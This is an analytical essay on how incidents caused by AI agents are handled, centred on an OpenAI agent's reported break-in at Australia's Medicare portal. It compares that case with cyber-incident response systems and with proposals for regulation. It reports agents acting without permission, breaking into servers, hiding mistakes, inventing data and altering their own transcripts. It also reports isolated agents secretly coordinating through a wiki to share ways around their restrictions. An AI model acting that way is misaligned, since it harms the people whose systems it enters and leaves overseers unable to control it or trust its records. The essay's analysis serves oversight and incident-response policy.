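*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese disclosed the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late notice. Three other government systems may also have been affected. OpenAI apologized on 29 September and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, The Queenslander, 2026).

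On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a new regulator that could penalize AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent tests, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested making it a criminal offense for companies not to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. OpenAI won't face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a news site that tracks such cases.

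None of this has changed developers' duties yet. The review asks officials only to "consider" a reporting deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no rule or start date. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027.

A deadline would have fixed only part of the problem. If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to submit one by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but the breach was already eight weeks old by then.

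### OpenAI's other published cases

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two new incidents "critical" but had taken months to find or disclose them.

The cases vary widely. Six that OpenAI published on 16 September included attempts to hide mistakes, invent data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. An agent that invents data may never touch anyone else's computer, in which case a CERT would have nothing to contain. OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues that day, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

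Two incidents involved large groups of agents. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares both with the way people communicate in disasters:

- From May, agents that were supposed to have read-only access to the Internet left about 17,000 edits on a dormant German programming wiki. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.
- During a test of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found one another through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days.

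Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened. OpenAI knew about the wiki incident for weeks before Reuters revealed it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. One of them said in a post quoted by Fortune that it refused to answer.

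OpenAI found some of its 19 listed cases by searching its old records, so the total doesn't show that its agents misbehave more often than its competitors' agents do.

### The Medicare case step by step

| Step | What the cyber system offered | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the break-in | Monitoring by the portal's owner | OpenAI found it weeks later in its own records | Missing |
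| Tell the victim | An inbox for security tips | OpenAI used it, and staff found the message after 36 hours | Worked, slowly |
| Tell the national response team | The Australian Cyber Security Centre | OpenAI wrote to Services Australia instead | Available but apparently unused |
| Reach an official contact point | Police contacts for suspected crimes | None had a clear remit for an agent acting on its own | Missing |
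| Control further sharing | TLP labels | The published parts of the e-mail show no label | Available but apparently unused |
| Protect the sender | US legal protection for reports to CISA | OpenAI wrote directly to a foreign agency | Available but apparently unused |
| Fix the server | The agency's security staff | Repairs were under way by 14 September | Worked |
| Alert national coordinators | The National Cyber Security Coordinator | The coordinator heard nine days after the e-mail | Available but unused at first |
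| Correct the agent's behavior | Nothing comparable to a patch | Only OpenAI could do this | Missing |

Only two organizations were well placed to detect the break-in. Services Australia could have spotted strange instructions in its server's logs, and OpenAI could have spotted them in its record of the agent's actions. CERTs mostly depend on others to notice and report intrusions, so better contacts between CERTs wouldn't have helped in June.

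The wording of OpenAI's e-mail probably mattered more than the address it was sent to. The company called the problem a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia set out to check whether it was real. In incident-response terms, an incident had already occurred, because an outsider had run commands on a government server. A message that began with the break-in might have gone straight to the agency's round-the-clock operations center. Staff were right to test the claim, since public inboxes attract false reports, but OpenAI had offered evidence that could have shortened the check.

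OpenAI could also have written to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). A national team handles urgent reports from strangers every day and knows whom to call at each agency. Australia also had a National Cyber Security Coordinator. The Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026) listed the coordinator's appointment among the government's achievements eight days before the breach. But a coordinator can do little until someone reports an incident.

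The police network could have had OpenAI's records preserved only if investigators suspected a crime. Australia's AI Safety Institute had more relevant expertise, but it too heard about the incident only after nine days.

TLP:AMBER would have suited the first message, if OpenAI had also allowed Services Australia to tell the national cyber authorities. Once the agency had repaired the server, it and OpenAI could have agreed on a public version for other developers and website owners.

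The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was in force on 10 September, would probably have protected the warning if OpenAI had sent it to CISA and let the agency contact Australia. Australia's "Limited Use" rules restrict what officials can do with information about an incident that organizations give the cyber authorities. The review recommended exploring similar protection for AI developers, including for near misses, which suggests the current rules don't clearly cover them.

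### Stopping and correcting the system

A developer can usually stop its own agent by ending the run. The defenders against Conficker had no such control over the infected machines. In this respect an escaped agent is easier to contain than a worm, if the developer knows about it. OpenAI didn't know for a week in the Hugging Face case, and by the time it found the Medicare breach there may have been nothing left to stop.

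Nobody has this control once a model's weights are public or stolen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Anyone can copy the files indefinitely and remove the built-in safeguards with a little extra training. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that gap holds, within about two years a model that only its developer can stop today will have an open equivalent that nobody can stop.

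But response teams have always dealt with software that nobody can recall. Copies of Log4j will stay in use for years, and responders warn owners and block attacks one network at a time. Large models also need powerful computers, so a hosting company can shut down a copy that is causing harm. The cyber system may therefore be a better model for incidents involving open-weight models than for those involving closed models, where a single company can handle most of the response.

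Fixing an AI agent is harder than fixing a server. Services Australia could fix its server, but the same agent might have found a different flaw in the next one. According to Simon, OpenAI thinks the agents in the group incidents opened unauthorized channels because of habits they had learned when training to work together. Changing such habits requires retraining and retesting the model, and a test may miss behavior that appears only occasionally.

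Defenders of the comparison can reasonably reply that human intruders can't be patched either. Security teams reduce the damage by limiting what an intruder can reach, and developers can restrict an agent's network access in the same way. Chatham House, a British think tank, also recommends circuit breakers that activate automatically when a model produces dangerous output, and switches for shutting systems down. These measures give the developer time to correct the model but don't correct it themselves.

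### Evidence and secrecy

Services Australia could see from its logs what had reached its server, but only OpenAI could show what the agent had been asked to do, whether it had tried other targets and how often similar agents did the same. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, and it let them quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. Even OpenAI's records were imperfect, because agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

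Victims of ordinary attacks also control most of the evidence and often keep it to themselves. Outsiders can sometimes investigate without a company's help. A group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the wiki incident from the edits the agents had made on a public site. The Medicare breach left no public record, so Australia depended on OpenAI to discover and explain it.

A developer may have good reasons to hold details back. From a full account of a break-in, criminals could learn the method, competitors could learn what a model can do, or a foreign government could learn how far American AI has advanced. Coordinated disclosure was designed for part of this problem, and OpenAI's e-mail shows that a victim can repair a server without reading the agent's reasoning. But a published flaw loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has installed the patch, while a description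 of how to get an agent to break into servers could stay useful for as long as similar models exist.

Chatham House suggests anonymous or combined reports where competition discourages sharing, though anonymity gives little protection among so few developers.

### A few rivals instead of hundreds of teams

FIRST has more than 834 member teams, most of which don't compete with one another. The White House's December plan covers only six companies, and several of them are direct rivals. If one stops sharing information, the others lose a large share of what they could learn. A newcomer to FIRST can also find sponsors that wouldn't profit from its failure, which would be hard among six AI companies.

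A small group has advantages. Six companies need only 15 working relationships for each to know all the others, while 834 teams would need more than 347,000. The first steps against Conficker were possible because only a few people, at three registries, had to agree. But a small group would still have to reach the many organizations whose servers an agent might enter, and those organizations already belong to the cyber system.

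### When people are too slow

The agent got into the Medicare portal in about an hour. Three days later, before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach, Australia's signals agency and its Five Eyes partners warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers (ASD, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). An agent that copied itself from server to server could finish spreading before two response teams had exchanged their first messages.

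Attacks could outpace human responders before AI agents existed. NotPetya infected Maersk's computers in seven minutes, and response teams were mainly useful afterwards. Speed did not decide the outcome in Australia, where the agent worked for an hour and people then delayed for three months. In the Hugging Face case, the agents kept going for days, so people would have had time to intervene if they had known. The cases so far support automatic detection more than they support giving up on human coordination.

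### A network or a central authority

The parts of the Medicare response that worked did not need a central coordinator. OpenAI wrote to the portal's owner, and the owner repaired the server. People who built the cyber system would expect this. Piscitello defended voluntary groups after Conficker, and West-Brown and Kossakowski doubted that any single body could win every country's trust. Trust is at least as hard to win in AI, because Chinese and American developers are unlikely to send their transcripts to the same office. A central body can also fail all at once, as CISA's collaborative nearly did when one contract expired.

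A network can only ask for cooperation, so no response team could have made OpenAI search its old records in June, write to Australia in August or open its files to independent investigators. Chatham House wants governments to give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises and to prepare emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly or restrict a system temporarily, subject to courts and transparency rules. Ortega's proposed agency would have similar powers.

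Chatham House is more cautious about an international authority. It thinks one may become feasible, but that it would be best to start with rapid-response teams within the existing network of AI safety institutes, among allies that already share intelligence. This would leave out China, where many of the leading open-weight models come from.

Simon, who works for Microsoft Security, takes a position between the two. He sees the wiki and Hugging Face incidents as failures of communication among organizations as well as among machines. The public heard about them late and unevenly, OpenAI held most of the evidence, and the disclosure framework it later wrote binds nobody else. Before the next emergency, Simon wants independent organizations to agree on a common procedure that defines a reportable incident, requires companies to preserve evidence and sets terms for outside access. He also wants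 a designated authority to coordinate the response.

His precedent is a procedure for using social media after an earthquake, which Israeli and Jordanian responders wrote together. In a cross-border exercise, a team that used social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, compared with 86.36% for a team using conventional methods. Those percentages match 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been only two people. The rescuers in the exercise also all wanted to find survivors. An AI company that has to report its own agent's break-in has much more reason to stay quiet, so a procedure that depends on consent would probably work less well.

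Simon's common definition would have helped in Australia, where OpenAI and Services Australia both treated a break-in as only a flaw. An authority with legal powers could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days unless it had also made OpenAI monitor its agents better.

The case for authority is strongest when one company controls the model, because a single order can stop every copy. It is much weaker for open-weight models, where an official would have to find and persuade each person running a copy, much as response teams do now. Even with closed models, Australia's planned regulator would have to rely on OpenAI or American officials to shut down an agent running in the United States, though it could fine the company for what it does to Australian systems.
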